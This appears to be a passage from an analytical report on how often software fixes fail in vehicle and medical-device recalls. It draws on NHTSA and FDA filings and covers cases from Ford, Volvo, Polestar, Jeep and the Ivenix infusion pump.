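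The first quarterly report lists 375,483 vehicles, or 99.8 percent, as remedied. Tesla therefore appears to have fixed almost the entire fleet at once if the time is measured from the recall. Counting from the start of the investigation, the fix came after 83 days and the recall after 538. For this fault, acting before a formal decision saved far more time than the 80 to 90 days saved in ordinary delivery. Mazda's new cars, by contrast, had improved software for sixteen months while its older cars waited for the recall.

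For those fifteen months, the power-steering fix, like Tesla's 2021 Autopilot update, was not recorded as a recall. The recall came after meetings with a regulator outside the United States, according to Automotive Dive. Tesla said the recall was not a response to the US investigation, Quartz (2026) reported.

Most of the recalled cars that lacked the fix when quarterly reporting began still lacked it a year later. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) shows the number falling from 758 to 528 over that year.

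## Vehicle software fixes that had to be repeated

When a software fix fails, the maker may have to recall the same cars again, so repeat recalls give a rough measure of how often this happens. AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls* counts 31 repeat recalls among 232 US software recalls in 2025, or 13.4 percent. For the first quarter of 2026, AutoSoftToday counted 5 among 39, or about 13 percent. Todd Warren, who wrote the 2025 analysis, is an adviser at Envorso, a consultancy that works with carmakers on software quality.

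### What the 13 percent figure counts

AutoSoftToday uses NHTSA's recall database to link each follow-up recall to the one it follows. The original recall is generation 1, the first follow-up is generation 2, and so on. AutoSoftToday's *Announcing Rework Tracking* defines a reworked recall as one whose first remedy was ineffective or incomplete, or introduced a new fault, but the count also includes recalls that a maker later widened to more vehicles or systems. The count therefore mixes failed fixes, which lower *s*, with new faults, which raise *r*, and includes some recalls that involve neither.

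The site attributes 42 percent of the repeats to software that missed the root cause, 18 percent to over-the-air updates that failed to install or caused a new problem, 15 percent to faults that also needed new hardware, 13 percent to fixes that worked in the laboratory but not on the road, and 12 percent to wider scope. These shares are probably rough judgments, because neither 15 nor 12 percent matches a whole number of recalls out of 31, or out of 45, another total in the article.

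The article gives 45 as the number of repeat recalls by all makers "when counting all generations" in one place, and as the number by Ford alone in another. Both can't be right, because the article also describes repeat recalls by Volvo and Polestar. The number of software recalls in 2025 also varies, from 232 in the annual article to 202 in the roundup for early 2026. The repeat rate for 2025 therefore ranges from 13 percent (31 of 232) to 22 percent (45 of 202), depending on the figures used. The announcement of the tracking feature gives 343 reworked recalls over four years. That is more than half of the 662 software recalls the roundup lists for 2022 to 2025, so the figure must count something else, perhaps the original recalls as well as the repeats.

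The figure for early 2026 is only weak confirmation, because 5 out of 39 is compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 27 percent. One Nissan recall also accounts for 323,917 of the 335,975 vehicles in those five repeats. Counting recalls rather than vehicles gives it the same weight as Ford's recall of two vans, described in AutoSoftToday's *Rearview Camera Display May Not Operate*.

A single Ford audit probably inflated the 2025 repeat rate. Ford wrote in *Our Commitment to Quality* (March 2025) that it had issued eighteen recalls to double-check earlier software repairs. If all eighteen are among the 31 repeats, the repeat rate for the other 2025 recalls was 13 out of 214, or 6 percent. If the total is 45 repeats instead, that rate was 27 out of 214, or 13 percent.

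Despite its faults, the figure can be compared with the rates for ordinary software. If the number of recalls is steady from year to year, the share that are repeats equals *R*, the average number of later fixes that each fix needs. An *R* between 0.13 and 0.22 means about 1.15 to 1.29 recalls per defect, which is close to what Yin and colleagues' data imply for operating systems. Counting updates that makers replaced without a recall would raise the number for vehicles. The rate doesn't show why fixes fail, and the reasons differ widely in the filings on individual recalls.

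### Ford's fuel injectors: a fault that software could not repair

Some Ford Escape and Bronco Sport vehicles have fuel injectors that can crack and leak fuel onto hot engine parts, which may start a fire. Ford approved recalls in November 2022 and March 2024, both with the same remedy. If fuel pressure dropped, new engine software warned the driver, shut off the high-pressure fuel pump, and reduced engine power and the temperature of parts that could ignite the fuel. Dealers also fitted a tube to drain leaked fuel away from the hot parts, but they left the cracked injector in the engine.

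Ford chose a software fix because the two recalls involved about 2.1 million injectors, and designing and making new ones would take a long time. Ford told NHTSA that a software solution "could be made available to all customers very quickly".

NHTSA opened a review of the remedy in April 2024. According to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025), the agency was concerned that the remedy did not replace the defective part and might create new hazards, such as fuel spilling near the spark plugs or onto the road. After more than a year of tests and meetings, Ford agreed to replace the injectors. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V467* (2025) covers 694,271 vehicles, and Ford estimated that 0.3 percent of them have the defect. Ford planned to start sending owners letters about the new injectors in late July 2026, more than three and a half years after it approved the first recall.

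How well the first remedy worked depends on what counts as the defect. If the defect is the cracked injector, *s* was zero, because the software could not repair it. The software may still have prevented fires. Ford found cracked injectors in eight vehicles that had caught fire, and six of those vehicles did not have the new software. This is consistent with the software preventing some fires but not all. These counts are not enough to calculate a success rate, because the filing does not include how many vehicles were driven with and without the software, or for how long.

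The formula *U* = 1/(*s* − *r*) assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. That assumption fails when the fault is in a physical part, because software updates cannot repair it. Software can still be worth sending as a stopgap. Ford mistakenly treated its software as the final remedy at first, then kept it as an interim remedy while owners waited for new injectors.

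AutoSoftToday lists this case as five recalls and describes the first three as software-only attempts. The filings show four recalls, and only the last changed the remedy. The second offered the same remedy as the first, apparently for additional vehicles. The third, in March 2025, covered 33,576 vehicles on which the earlier recalls' software had not been installed correctly. The fourth recall on AutoSoftToday's list, 25V442, is unrelated. Ford's *New Vehicle Demonstration / Delivery Hold* (2026) shows that it concerns the infotainment system and rearview camera. The site also labels the March 2025 recall generation 3 in its annual article but generation 4 in *Cracked Fuel Injector May Leak and Cause a Fire*. A long chain of recalls is therefore weak evidence of repeated failed fixes unless someone has checked the filings.

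### Volvo and Polestar: new code that did not cure the fault

US law requires new cars to show the driver a rearview image when reversing. Volvo received its first report of a temporarily unavailable camera in April 2021, according to AutoInformed, a car-industry news site. The company filed a recall four years later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-282* (2025) covers 413,151 vehicles, and Volvo estimated that all of them had the defect.

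The repair campaign went well by the usual measure, the completion rate. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V282* (2026) lists 135,417 vehicles as remedied by the end of June 2025 and 381,641 by the end of December. The December figure was 92.56 percent of the recalled vehicles, excluding 822 that no longer needed a repair. Honda's engine-stall recall reached about the same rate after five quarters.

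But the new software did not fix the fault. Volvo began investigating new customer complaints on July 7, 2025, ten days after it had started notifying owners. It finished the investigation on December 19 and filed a second recall four days later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2025) covers the same 413,151 vehicles and requires the new remedy even for those already repaired, so the completion rate went back to zero. Volvo planned to release the next version at the end of March 2026.

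The investigation took 165 days, and Volvo kept installing the old remedy during it. Another 246,224 vehicles received it between the end of June and the end of December. This may have done little harm if the software was no worse than what it replaced, but the owners had reason to believe their cameras were fixed.

Polestar, whose filings name Volvo Car Corporation as the maker of the camera software, needed three recalls for a similar fault in the Polestar 2. Because the two companies share a supplier, their failures are probably not independent evidence about how often camera fixes fail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V615* (2026) has an unusually full chronology:

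- **First attempt.** Polestar had its first customer complaint in March 2021 and launched a recall in June 2024, six weeks after questions from NHTSA. It released the software on July 1. In August NHTSA asked about five complaints from owners, and in February 2025 about another 13.
- **Second attempt.** Polestar announced a second recall in April 2025 and released new software on June 16. NHTSA asked for more information about the remedy's effectiveness in July.
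- **Third attempt.** On September 8, 2025, Polestar concluded that both remedies "were ineffective". It began validating a third version in February 2026 and planned to send it over the air from April 20.

The second attempt was based on a more detailed diagnosis. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-280* (2025), the camera and the infotainment computer could lose synchronization. The old software switched the connection between them on and off as needed, while the new version kept it on all the time. If the two still lost synchronization, the new version reset the video receiver instead of only displaying an error message. It took Polestar 84 days to conclude that this fix hadn't worked.

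Polestar took longer to detect that the first remedy had failed. It gives the detection date as March 25, 2025, which was 267 days after it released the software and the day of a meeting that NHTSA had requested. In both cases, according to the company's chronology, NHTSA asked questions before Polestar decided to try again. The 18 complaints behind those questions came from a fleet of more than 25,000 cars. Without an agency that collects complaints and compares them with past recalls, the fault might well have lasted longer.

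These cases also show that *s* means something different for software than for physical repairs. When mechanics replace a part in 100,000 cars, some of the repairs will go wrong, but most of the cars will be fixed. A software update puts the same code in every car, so if the code doesn't remove the fault, every car still has it. The fault may appear less often, but neither company published figures on that. So when *s* averages 0.87 across many software recalls, it is more accurate to assume that most recalls fix nearly all the cars that install the update and a few fix none than that each recall fixes 87 percent of its cars.

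### Ford's audit: repairs that dealers recorded but did not complete

A sound update can also fail because it never reaches the car's computer. In November 2024, Ford's quality staff asked for an audit of the software on vehicles that dealers had repaired under a sample of earlier recalls and service campaigns. For the first three campaigns Ford checked, the data were not good enough to confirm that the right software was installed. Ford then built a database of the software versions for earlier campaigns and began checking the current software on every vehicle dealers had repaired under several of those campaigns.

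Ford's *Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination* for one campaign reports that 98.2 percent of the repairs had the correct software. Ford found 98.8 percent for another campaign, but only 94.1 and 86.1 percent for two more. For the injector recalls, the figures were 91.6 percent for the first and 97.7 percent for the second. Ford knew of four underhood fires among the vehicles that dealers had missed, though it could not confirm that cracked injectors caused them. The lowest figure was 85.7 percent, for a 2023 rearview camera recall, according to a Ford filing quoted by AutoInformed.

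Ford described these results as encouraging because the "vast majority" of repairs were successful, which is partly fair. The published figures may also make the average campaign look worse than it was, because a campaign with no errors would not have led to a new recall. But a failure rate of 14 percent is as large as the entire repeat rate that AutoSoftToday reports, and it doesn't include faults in the software itself.

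Ford says a car far behind on updates may need several downloads in sequence to reach the current version. A technician who stops too early leaves the car with the wrong software. Since January 2025, Ford has required technicians to obtain an approval code confirming the software version. Without that code, Ford doesn't pay the dealer's claim and the recall stays open for that vehicle.

The audit then moved to older recalls, which dealers had handled with an earlier service tool and whose records had large gaps. This led to another set of repeat recalls in June 2026. *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right, Has To Re-Recall Over 387,000 Vehicles* (Hughes, 2026) puts the total at more than 387,000 vehicles. The largest recall covers Ford Focus cars from a 2018 recall over a valve that can stick open and stall the engine. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V369* (2026) lists 257,868 of these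 cars, after Ford added those in US territories that its search filter had left out. Miami Herald's *Ford Is Recalling 100,000 F-150s Because Earlier Fixes May Not Have Worked* reports that more than 100,000 F-150 pickups are also in the set.

The Focus recall's total of 257,868 includes cars that Ford confirmed to have the wrong software and cars whose version it could not confirm because of missing records, so it is not a count of failed repairs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V376* (2026), on a clutch fault in 5,252 cars, combines the same two groups. Neither filing gives the size of each group. Many of the cars may have had the right software for years, but Ford could not tell which.

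Repeating the same update makes sense for this kind of failure. If 86 percent of installations succeed and each attempt is independent, a second round leaves only about 2 percent of the repaired cars without the fix. The real share could be higher, because a car that was too far behind to update properly the first time may have the same trouble again. Checking the version after each repair helps catch these cars. Over-the-air delivery should also help, because it removes the technician and lets the car report its own version, but only if the report is accurate. Reports in Ford's system were not always accurate.

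### Why a high completion rate does not show that the defect is gone

The share of a fleet that is actually free of the defect depends on three quantities:

Share cured = completion rate × share of recorded repairs with the correct software × share of those vehicles in which the software cures the fault

NHTSA's quarterly reports give the share of recalled cars that received a fix, but not the share in which the fix worked. In Volvo's first camera recall, 92.56 percent of the cars received the software update, but it worked in none of them, or in so few that Volvo had to start again with every car.

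NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V342* (2025) lists 322,935 of the 442,973 vehicles in Ford's 2023 camera recall as remedied by the end of March 2025, a completion rate of 73 percent. That month Ford recalled 49,399 of them again because dealers had repaired them incorrectly. Without those vehicles, the rate is 62 percent, even if the software worked wherever it was installed. The official count of remedied vehicles never fell, because the incorrectly repaired ones moved to a separate recall with its own completion rate. It had reached 350,996 by September.

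Polestar's reports show a 100% completion rate for software that the company later judged ineffective. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V477* (2025) lists 23,713 of 25,825 cars as remedied by the end of March 2025, with 724 owners who could not be reached. Three months later it lists all 25,825 cars as remedied and no unreachable owners. Polestar probably closed the old recall by marking every car as done, since it is unlikely to have found and repaired every remaining car in the same quarter that it replaced the remedy.

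The 98 percent figure Tesla reported for its Autopilot recall has the same limitation, since it measures delivery and not whether drivers became more attentive. Ford's approval code would not solve this problem either, because it confirms only that a car has the intended version. The cars that installed Volvo's and Polestar's failed updates would have passed that check.

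## Vehicle updates that introduced new faults

Volvo's first camera update of 2025 did not fix the camera fault, and it introduced a fault that could disable the brakes in about 11,500 plug-in hybrid and electric cars. A few other recalls also began with an update that damaged something in a working car. The filings show how each fault happened and, in two cases, how long the manufacturer took to notice it.

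### Volvo: a camera update that could disable the brakes

Volvo's hybrids have a "B" driving mode and its electric cars have a one-pedal mode. In both, the motor slows the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator, so a driver can go down a long hill without touching the brake pedal. After the update, if a driver coasted downhill in either mode for about 100 seconds, the brake pedal could stop producing brake pressure without warning.

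Volvo traced the fault to version 3.5.14 of the brake control module's software, released on April 25, 2025, according to the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025). That filing covers 14,014 vehicles. Volvo's amended filing of June 24, published under the same title, reduces the number to 11,469, probably because the first one counted most of the XC60s twice. The amended filing also mentions three related accidents, none with injuries.

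Neither filing mentions the camera, but in a public warning in July, NHTSA traced the brake defect to the OTA remedy for the camera recall. It isn't clear why a camera fix changed the brake software. Volvo Cars listed "Total Upgrade" packages as the parts for the brake repair, so the company may update many of a car's computers together. If so, owners who needed new camera software also received new brake software.

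Volvo received the first report of the symptom on May 13, 18 days after the release. Its engineers needed another 29 days to reproduce the fault, so detection took 47 days. A test was unlikely to trigger the fault by accident because a car going 30 miles an hour travels more than 0.8 miles in 100 seconds, and a tester would need a hill that long or a good simulation of one. Volvo acted quickly after reproducing the fault, issuing a safety notice to owners the next day, June 12, and launching a recall with corrected software on June 16.

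NHTSA told owners to turn off "B" mode or one-pedal driving until they had installed the fix, which was another OTA update. About 1,000 cars still lacked the update on July 15, so more than 90 percent had it within a month. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V392* (2026) lists 11,387 cars, or 99.3 percent, as remedied by the end of March 2026.

The camera fix did not work, so the update had little or no benefit to weigh against the brake fault. Volvo had installed the camera remedy in 135,417 cars by the end of June, and 11,469 cars had the brake fault, so *r* in the break-even formula was roughly 0.08. Suppose the camera fix had worked and had arrived 85 days sooner than a workshop repair, and the brake fault lasted 52 days, from the release to the recall. The early update would still have done more harm than waiting if the brake fault was more than about 20 times as harmful per day as the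 camera fault, which seems likely for a total loss of braking.

Volvo was more cautious with the replacement camera software. Volvo Cars (2026) told dealers that the final version was available in their workshop system from February 16, 2026, and that a phased over-the-air release would follow. The brake fault may have been one reason.

### Jeep: a communications update that cut drive power

FCA US, the Stellantis subsidiary that makes Jeeps, recognized within days that an update to its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrid was bad. The trade site WardsAuto describes it as an infotainment update released on October 10, 2025. The Drive, a car news site, says it was meant to patch the telematics system, which handles the car's wireless connection. Owners soon reported that their cars were losing power, and some were left stranded.

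According to FCA US in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the new software could cause "incomplete communication" between the telematics unit and the hybrid control processor. The processor could then reset, which could cut drive power without warning if the vehicle was moving. The filing doesn't specify which messages were incomplete.

On October 11 a company representative urged people on an owners' forum not to install the update. Jeep withdrew it, but many owners had already downloaded it, and the company advised them to avoid the hybrid and electric modes. On October 14 NHTSA called FCA US to report more than 200 complaints, and Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, reported seven more in writing. The company's safety office opened its investigation that day, decided two days later that there was a safety defect, and filed the recall on October 17. Detection took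 one day if the forum post counts as recognition, or four days if the start of the formal investigation does.

The recall covers 24,238 vehicles, and FCA US estimated that all of them had the defect. It identified them from its records of which cars had received the update, an advantage of over-the-air delivery over poorly documented workshop repairs. By October 15 the company had 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records that might relate to the fault. If each record concerns a different car, they cover about 1 percent of the recalled vehicles. The company had no warranty claims yet, probably because dealers hadn't had time to submit any, so a maker that relied mainly on warranty data would have noticed the fault later. FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries.

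The interim fix was "an update to the backend policy", which probably means a change on the company's servers and not new code in the car. It was in place by the time of the filing, a week after the release. FCA US also ordered dealers to stop selling the affected cars. In its draft owner letter, included in *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), FCA US wrote that a final remedy was "not currently available". A copy of NHTSA's recall entry, *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025), still lists the remedy as under development after the company mailed interim letters on November 20. FCA US could stop the loss of power in days but needed more than a month to produce a permanent repair.

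### Ford: the wrong brake file

An over-the-air update caused a new fault in the Ford Mustang Mach-E, which led to two recalls. The original, 24V777, which NHTSA acknowledged in October 2024, covered 50 cars. The second, 25V513, covers only eight, all 2021 models that dealers had repaired incorrectly, according to NHTSA's *Loss of Power Brake Assist* (2025). AutoSoftToday cites the second recall, not the original, as an example of an update causing a new fault.

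Ford's *Important Safety Recall Reminder* (2026) calls the problem "Incorrect ABS Calibration File Deployed Via OTA". A calibration file contains the settings that fit the anti-lock braking system (ABS) software to a particular vehicle. Transport Canada likewise wrote that certain cars may have received the wrong update. Carscoops' *Ford's OTA Update Glitch Can Disable Critical Braking And Stability Systems* explains that with this file, the braking system could switch to a default configuration without power assist. The brakes still worked, but the driver had to push the pedal harder and farther. The car also lost anti-lock braking, stability control, traction control and pre-collision assist. Unlike Volvo's fault, this one set off warning lights when the driver started the car.

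Ford's notices don't give the update's purpose. They also don't give its release date, so how long the fault took to detect is unknown. As an interim measure, Ford told dealers to contact its support center before delivering any affected new car, and to offer owners pick-up and delivery for the repair. It did not tell owners to stop driving their cars.

Dealers had to load the correct calibration to fix the fault, and this also went wrong in some cars. A programming tool failed to load the right software, and Ford found that software in only 84.5 percent of the recalled cars, according to Carscoops' *Ford's 97th Recall Is For A Recall Fix That Didn't Fix Anything* (2025). Ford recalled the eight cars again in August 2025. In its *Safety Recall Notice 25S81* (2025), Ford promises owners an extra check that the software has installed correctly. Ford was still preparing reminder letters for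 the first recall in February 2026, sixteen months later, so at least one of those cars apparently still had no recorded repair.

### How a change to one unit can break another

A car contains many small computers, called control units, which exchange messages and share a power supply. If engineers change one unit, they may alter the timing or content of its messages, or how much power it draws. Another unit that depends on the old behavior may then fail, even though nobody has changed its software.

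Jeep's recall fits this description best, since an update to the telematics unit caused a different processor to reset. The other two recalls are weaker evidence. Volvo attributed its fault to a faulty change in the brake software, and Ford sent out the wrong file. Better testing of how units affect each other might not have caught either fault. Volvo needed to test the brakes under an unusual driving pattern, and Ford needed to check that each car was receiving the right file.

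Honda's recall of more than a quarter of a million Accord Hybrids in November 2025 shows the interaction in more detail. The cars left the factory with the fault, so this was not a bad update to cars on the road, but it began in the same way, with additions to a working design. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V785* (2025) describes an integrated control module whose processor can reset while the car is moving, which cuts drive power. The module manages the hybrid system. Honda's explanation has several steps:

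- The supplier misunderstood the specifications of a component and wrote monitoring software that mistook internal communication errors for a failing processor.
- Engineers gave the module new functions to control, which increased its electrical load and the electrical noise.
- The noise caused communication errors.
- The monitoring software took these errors for a processor failure and reset the module.

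The monitoring software had a flaw from the start, but it would have mattered little while communication errors were rare. The new functions could have exposed the flaw even if they had no faults of their own. Testing the monitoring software or the new functions alone might have missed the problem.

Such a fault can also be much harder to detect than Jeep's. Honda learned of the problem in March 2024, about twenty months before the recall. It estimated that 0.3 percent of the cars had the defect (WardsAuto, 2025), whereas FCA US estimated 100 percent for the Wranglers. Honda owners have to go to a dealer to get the new software that fixes it.

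Changes to hardware can also introduce faults. Volkswagen and Audi recalled cars in 2022 because a warning could come too late if all four tires lost pressure at the same rate. The company had changed the hardware of the brake control unit without adapting the related software.

Testing a changed unit alone will usually miss such faults. FCA US's filing doesn't describe how the company tested its update, but suppose an engineer connects only the telematics unit to a test bench, sends it the messages it should receive and checks its replies. The engineer can't see the hybrid processor reset because it isn't connected. Adding the processor would reveal the fault only if the test reproduced the conditions that cause the reset.

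Testing every combination isn't practical either. A car with 50 control units has 1,225 pairs of units. If each unit can run any of three software versions, each pair has nine combinations, for a total of about 11,000. Many pairs never interact, but faults can also involve three units, or depend on temperature, battery charge or driving style.

Cars of the same model also grow less alike as they age. Volvo's brake recall included some cars from model years 2020 to 2024 only if they had received a replacement brake control module. Two otherwise identical cars could respond differently to the same update because one had been repaired. A maker that tests an update only on new cars would miss this. An OTA update can reach both cars on the same night, whereas a dealer updating them one at a time has some chance of noticing a problem with the first before updating the second.

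### Whether anyone has counted such recalls

Nobody appears to have published the share of software recalls caused by earlier updates. The closest figure is AutoSoftToday's 18 percent for repeat recalls, which combines failed installations with new faults. Its example of a new fault is the recall of eight Mach-Es, but Ford filed that recall because of a failed dealer repair. Counting repeat recalls also misses cases like Jeep's, where the update that caused the fault was not a recall remedy.

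Counting these recalls would mean reading each filing. The Part 573 form has a field for the number of a related recall, but Volvo left it blank in both versions of its brake filing. Anyone searching that field, or the text for "camera", would miss the link to the camera recall. An investigator would also have to decide whether to count faults like Honda's, which came from changes made before the cars were sold. Including them would raise the count considerably.

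At least two recalls in 2025, Jeep's and Volvo's, resulted from a faulty update to cars already in use. Those two are just under 1 percent of the 232 software recalls AutoSoftToday counted that year, but the true share is probably higher.

These failed OTA updates may be well known because they are unusual. Stranded drivers post on forums, and a video of a car without brakes gets attention, but nobody has a reason to write about an update that works, so the three recalls shouldn't be treated as a failure rate. Volvo's corrective brake update, for instance, reached almost every affected car, and it left a public record only because the previous update had gone so badly.

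However, mild new faults go unrecorded along with the successes, so the missing records don't all favor the makers. Records are probably more complete for faults that affect braking or drive power, since Ford filed a recall for as few as eight cars. But even those filings depend on someone tracing the fault to the update, which is much easier when hundreds of owners complain in the same weekend than when a few cars fail over many months.

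## Medical device software: corrections, changes and new recalls

Medical devices, unlike vehicles, have an FDA count of software recalls caused by earlier software changes. The agency analyzed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 (7.7 percent) to software. In 192 of those 242 (79 percent), the defect came from a software change made after the maker had begun distributing the device. The count appears in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the FDA's guide for makers on checking that their software works as intended.

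The 79 percent figure means that most of the software defects behind these recalls were not in the original product. Like the vehicle counts, it doesn't show how often a change fails.

The figure may also be out of date. A rule that took effect in June 1997 requires device makers to plan, review and validate software changes. Most of the period the FDA studied came before that rule, so faulty changes may have become less common since.

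### Why newer records seem to show fewer faulty changes

The recall records that Chen and colleagues collected appear to show a very large fall since the 1990s in the share of software recalls attributed to changes. Of the 43,100 records for devices without AI, 3,715 (about 9 percent) have a software cause code, which is close to the software share in the 1990s. But only 283 of the 3,715, or 7.6 percent, have a code that refers to a change (157 have "software design change" and 126 have "software change control"). Another 3,103 have the code "software design".

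The 79 percent comes from an older FDA count of defects introduced by a change, while the 7.6 percent comes from cause codes, which describe the kind of mistake someone made. If a maker adds a badly designed feature to a pump that was working well, the defect could reasonably be coded as either "software design" or "software design change". If 79 percent were still the true share, about 2,950 of the 3,715 records would come from changes, and the two change codes would identify only about one in ten of them. The codes alone can't show whether 79 percent is still the true share.

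One problem can also produce several recall records if it affects several products, so a bug in software that five scanners share may count five times. Chen and colleagues' records cover only 510(k) devices, whereas the FDA described its older count as covering medical device recalls in general.

Even the overall share of recalls due to software depends on how researchers classify them. In *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, Kramer, Baker and colleagues (2012) read the stated reasons for 1,845 recalls from January 2009 to May 2011 and attributed 15.1 percent to software. That is well above the share in Chen and colleagues' coded records. The periods and devices differ, but the gap suggests that the codes miss some software faults.

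### Modified devices and their recalls

Another approach is to count the changes to each device and see whether devices with more changes have more recalls. This is possible for high-risk devices such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, which the FDA reviews through a stricter route called premarket approval. To modify one afterwards, the maker files a supplement for the FDA to approve.

Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, followed 373 devices that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021, the agency had approved 10,776 supplements for them, a median of 2.5 per device per year. Makers had recalled 97 of the devices (26 percent), 66 of them more than once.

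Each extra supplement per year was associated with a 28 percent higher recall hazard (the rate at which recalls occur), and a 32 percent higher hazard for Class I recalls. If the effect multiplies with each supplement, a device with five supplements a year (the upper quartile) has about 2.6 times the recall hazard of one with 1.2 (the lower quartile). This is only a rough estimate, because the statistical model used the square root of the cumulative number of supplements, and it is not obvious how that translates into a fixed effect per supplement.

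The study can't show that modifications cause recalls. Dubin and colleagues point out that a heavily used device may have more of both. Recalls could also lead to modifications, since makers often have to modify a recalled device to fix the fault. Most of the modifications did not involve software. About 68 percent were changes to manufacturing, such as a new sterilization method, and 15 percent were changes to design or components. Of the 193 recalls, 21 had "software design" as their cause.

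The study includes a count of changes, which vehicle recall files lack. Even if modifications had caused all 193 recalls, there would have been fewer than two recalls per 100 modifications. Counting only the 1,635 design changes raises this upper limit to about 12 per 100 design changes. The true rates must be lower, since some recalls surely concerned faults in the original device. These rates also leave out any fault that did not lead to a recall.

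Finding the true rate would require tracing each recall to a particular change, and the FDA's database often doesn't allow that. For example, in 2010 the FDA approved a design change to the bend relief of the HeartMate II, a pump that assists a failing heart. In 2012 the maker recalled the pump because bend reliefs were coming loose. The recall entry doesn't mention the earlier change.

Panel-track supplements cover the riskiest modifications and are the only ones for which the FDA requires clinical data. Dubin and colleagues found no association between these supplements and a higher recall hazard after accounting for the total number of supplements. They suggest that the clinical data may offer some protection, but the evidence is weak because there were only 132 panel-track supplements.

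### The Ivenix pump: a cure that needed a recall

The software corrections to the Ivenix infusion pump are unusually well documented. Hospitals use the pump to deliver drugs, blood and other fluids to patients at a controlled rate. Its maker, Fresenius Kabi, recalled the pump's software five times between March 2024 and April 2026. The FDA put all five recalls in its most serious class.

| Letter to customers | Software recalled | Problems | Corrected version |
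|---|---|---|---|
| March 7, 2024 | 5.8.0 | Eleven anomalies that could cause underdose, overdose or delay | 5.9.1 |
| August 30, 2024 | 5.9.1 and earlier | Valve and processor malfunctions, unresponsive screen, security flaw | 5.9.2 |
| January 10, 2025 | 5.9.2 and earlier | Pump failure after repeated silencing of an alarm; possible over-infusion | 5.10 |
| November 14, 2025 | 5.10.1 and earlier | Wrong battery capacity; freeze after certain entries | 5.10.2 |
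| April 30, 2026 | 5.10.2 | False battery-health reading, then shutdown | Expected July 2026 |

Three of the five consecutive recalls cover a version "and earlier", which suggests that the faults were already in older software and the latest update had not removed them. The five recalls therefore don't show that four fixes failed. Some of the faults would have been hard to find. According to FDA's *Update on Alert*, the pump could stop working if someone paused the alarm sound 70 times or more during an alarm. FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction*, which covers the August 2024 recall, describes a fault that appeared only when a pump repeatedly failed to get a network address from the server.

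Version 5.10.2, by contrast, fixed problems in the earlier software but introduced a new fault. In the earlier software, a pump that had run for a long time on its battery could overstate the remaining charge and shut down without its usual warnings 30, 15, 5 and 1 minutes beforehand. Another fault could freeze the pump when a nurse entered a rate with two leading zeros. FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* links two serious injuries to the recall and advises hospitals to install 5.10.2 "as soon as possible".

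The FDA publicized that recall in February 2026, and on April 30 Fresenius Kabi wrote to customers again. The new version "introduced an anomaly", according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*. The pump could report a false battery health value, typically 69 percent, and sound a "Battery Extremely Low" alarm. It would then shut down within five minutes unless someone plugged it in.

In November, Fresenius Kabi had told hospitals to check battery health after installing 5.10.2 and to replace both batteries in any pump showing 70 percent or less. A hospital that followed this advice could have replaced good batteries because the update had made the reading wrong.

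The April letter came 167 days after the letter that recommended 5.10.2. This is a rough measure of the detection time, since the notices omit both the software's release date and the date Fresenius Kabi recognized the fault. Volvo took 47 days to recognize its brake fault.

Whether hospitals would have been better off waiting for a sound version depends on how the two battery faults compare. The new one may be milder, since an alarm gives staff a few minutes to find a socket. Fresenius Kabi had reported no serious injuries from it by April 30. Suppose a hospital updated its pumps on the day of the November letter and got a corrected version on July 1, leaving them with the new fault for 229 days. If the two faults were equally harmful and affected the same pumps, updating did less harm than waiting only if a sound version would have arrived more than 229 days after the letter. If the new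 fault was half as harmful, the threshold falls to about 115 days. It falls further because the update also fixed the leading-zeros fault.

It isn't clear whether the July version was released. The FDA's notice still describes it as expected, and the database entry for the April recall is still open. In late September, GMJ News' *Fresenius Kabi Issues Software Correction for Ivenix Infusion Pumps* (2026) repeated the advice to keep the pumps plugged in until the corrective update, but it may have been restating the FDA's notice.

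The Ivenix entries also show how unreliable the cause codes are. The April 2026 recall is the FDA's clearest case of a change introducing a fault, but a count of the change codes would leave it out, because FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall LVP software of the Ivenix Infusion System (IIS)* (2026) gives the cause as "Software design (manufacturing process)". FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Ivenix Infusion System (IIS), LVP Software; LVPSW0005* (2025) gives the cause of the January 2025 recall as "Software Design Change", so the count would include it, even though its faults were apparently in older versions too. The FDA says it may revise a cause until it closes the recall.

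In September 2022, customers received an earlier update, version 5.2.1, which fixed a false alarm that could stop the pump. They received no letter about the defect. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Ivenix Infusion System (IIS), LVP Software* (2024) labels the fix "retroactively reported", and the FDA posted the entry in March 2024, about 18 months after the update. Only three units were in use when the update went out. The entry for the April 2026 recall lists 32 systems, each of which probably includes many pumps, so a bad update now reaches many more patients.

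### Insulin pumps that depend on other products

An insulin pump may work with a phone app and a glucose sensor, so a fault in one product can affect another. Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of its iPhone app because it could drain the battery of the user's insulin pump, and a pump with an empty battery stops delivering insulin. Healio's *Tandem updates recall of mobile app causing rapid battery depletion* (2024) reports that Tandem told all users on March 26, 2024, to install version 2.7.1 or later.

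The new version didn't fix the fault for everyone. On August 9, Tandem warned that pumps might still be losing charge, 136 days after its first notice. It released version 2.8.2 eleven days later, according to the FDA bulletin *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*. In Jeep's case, new software in one unit also disrupted another. Jeep's engineers could inspect both units in the same car, whereas Tandem's app runs on phones that its users choose and configure.

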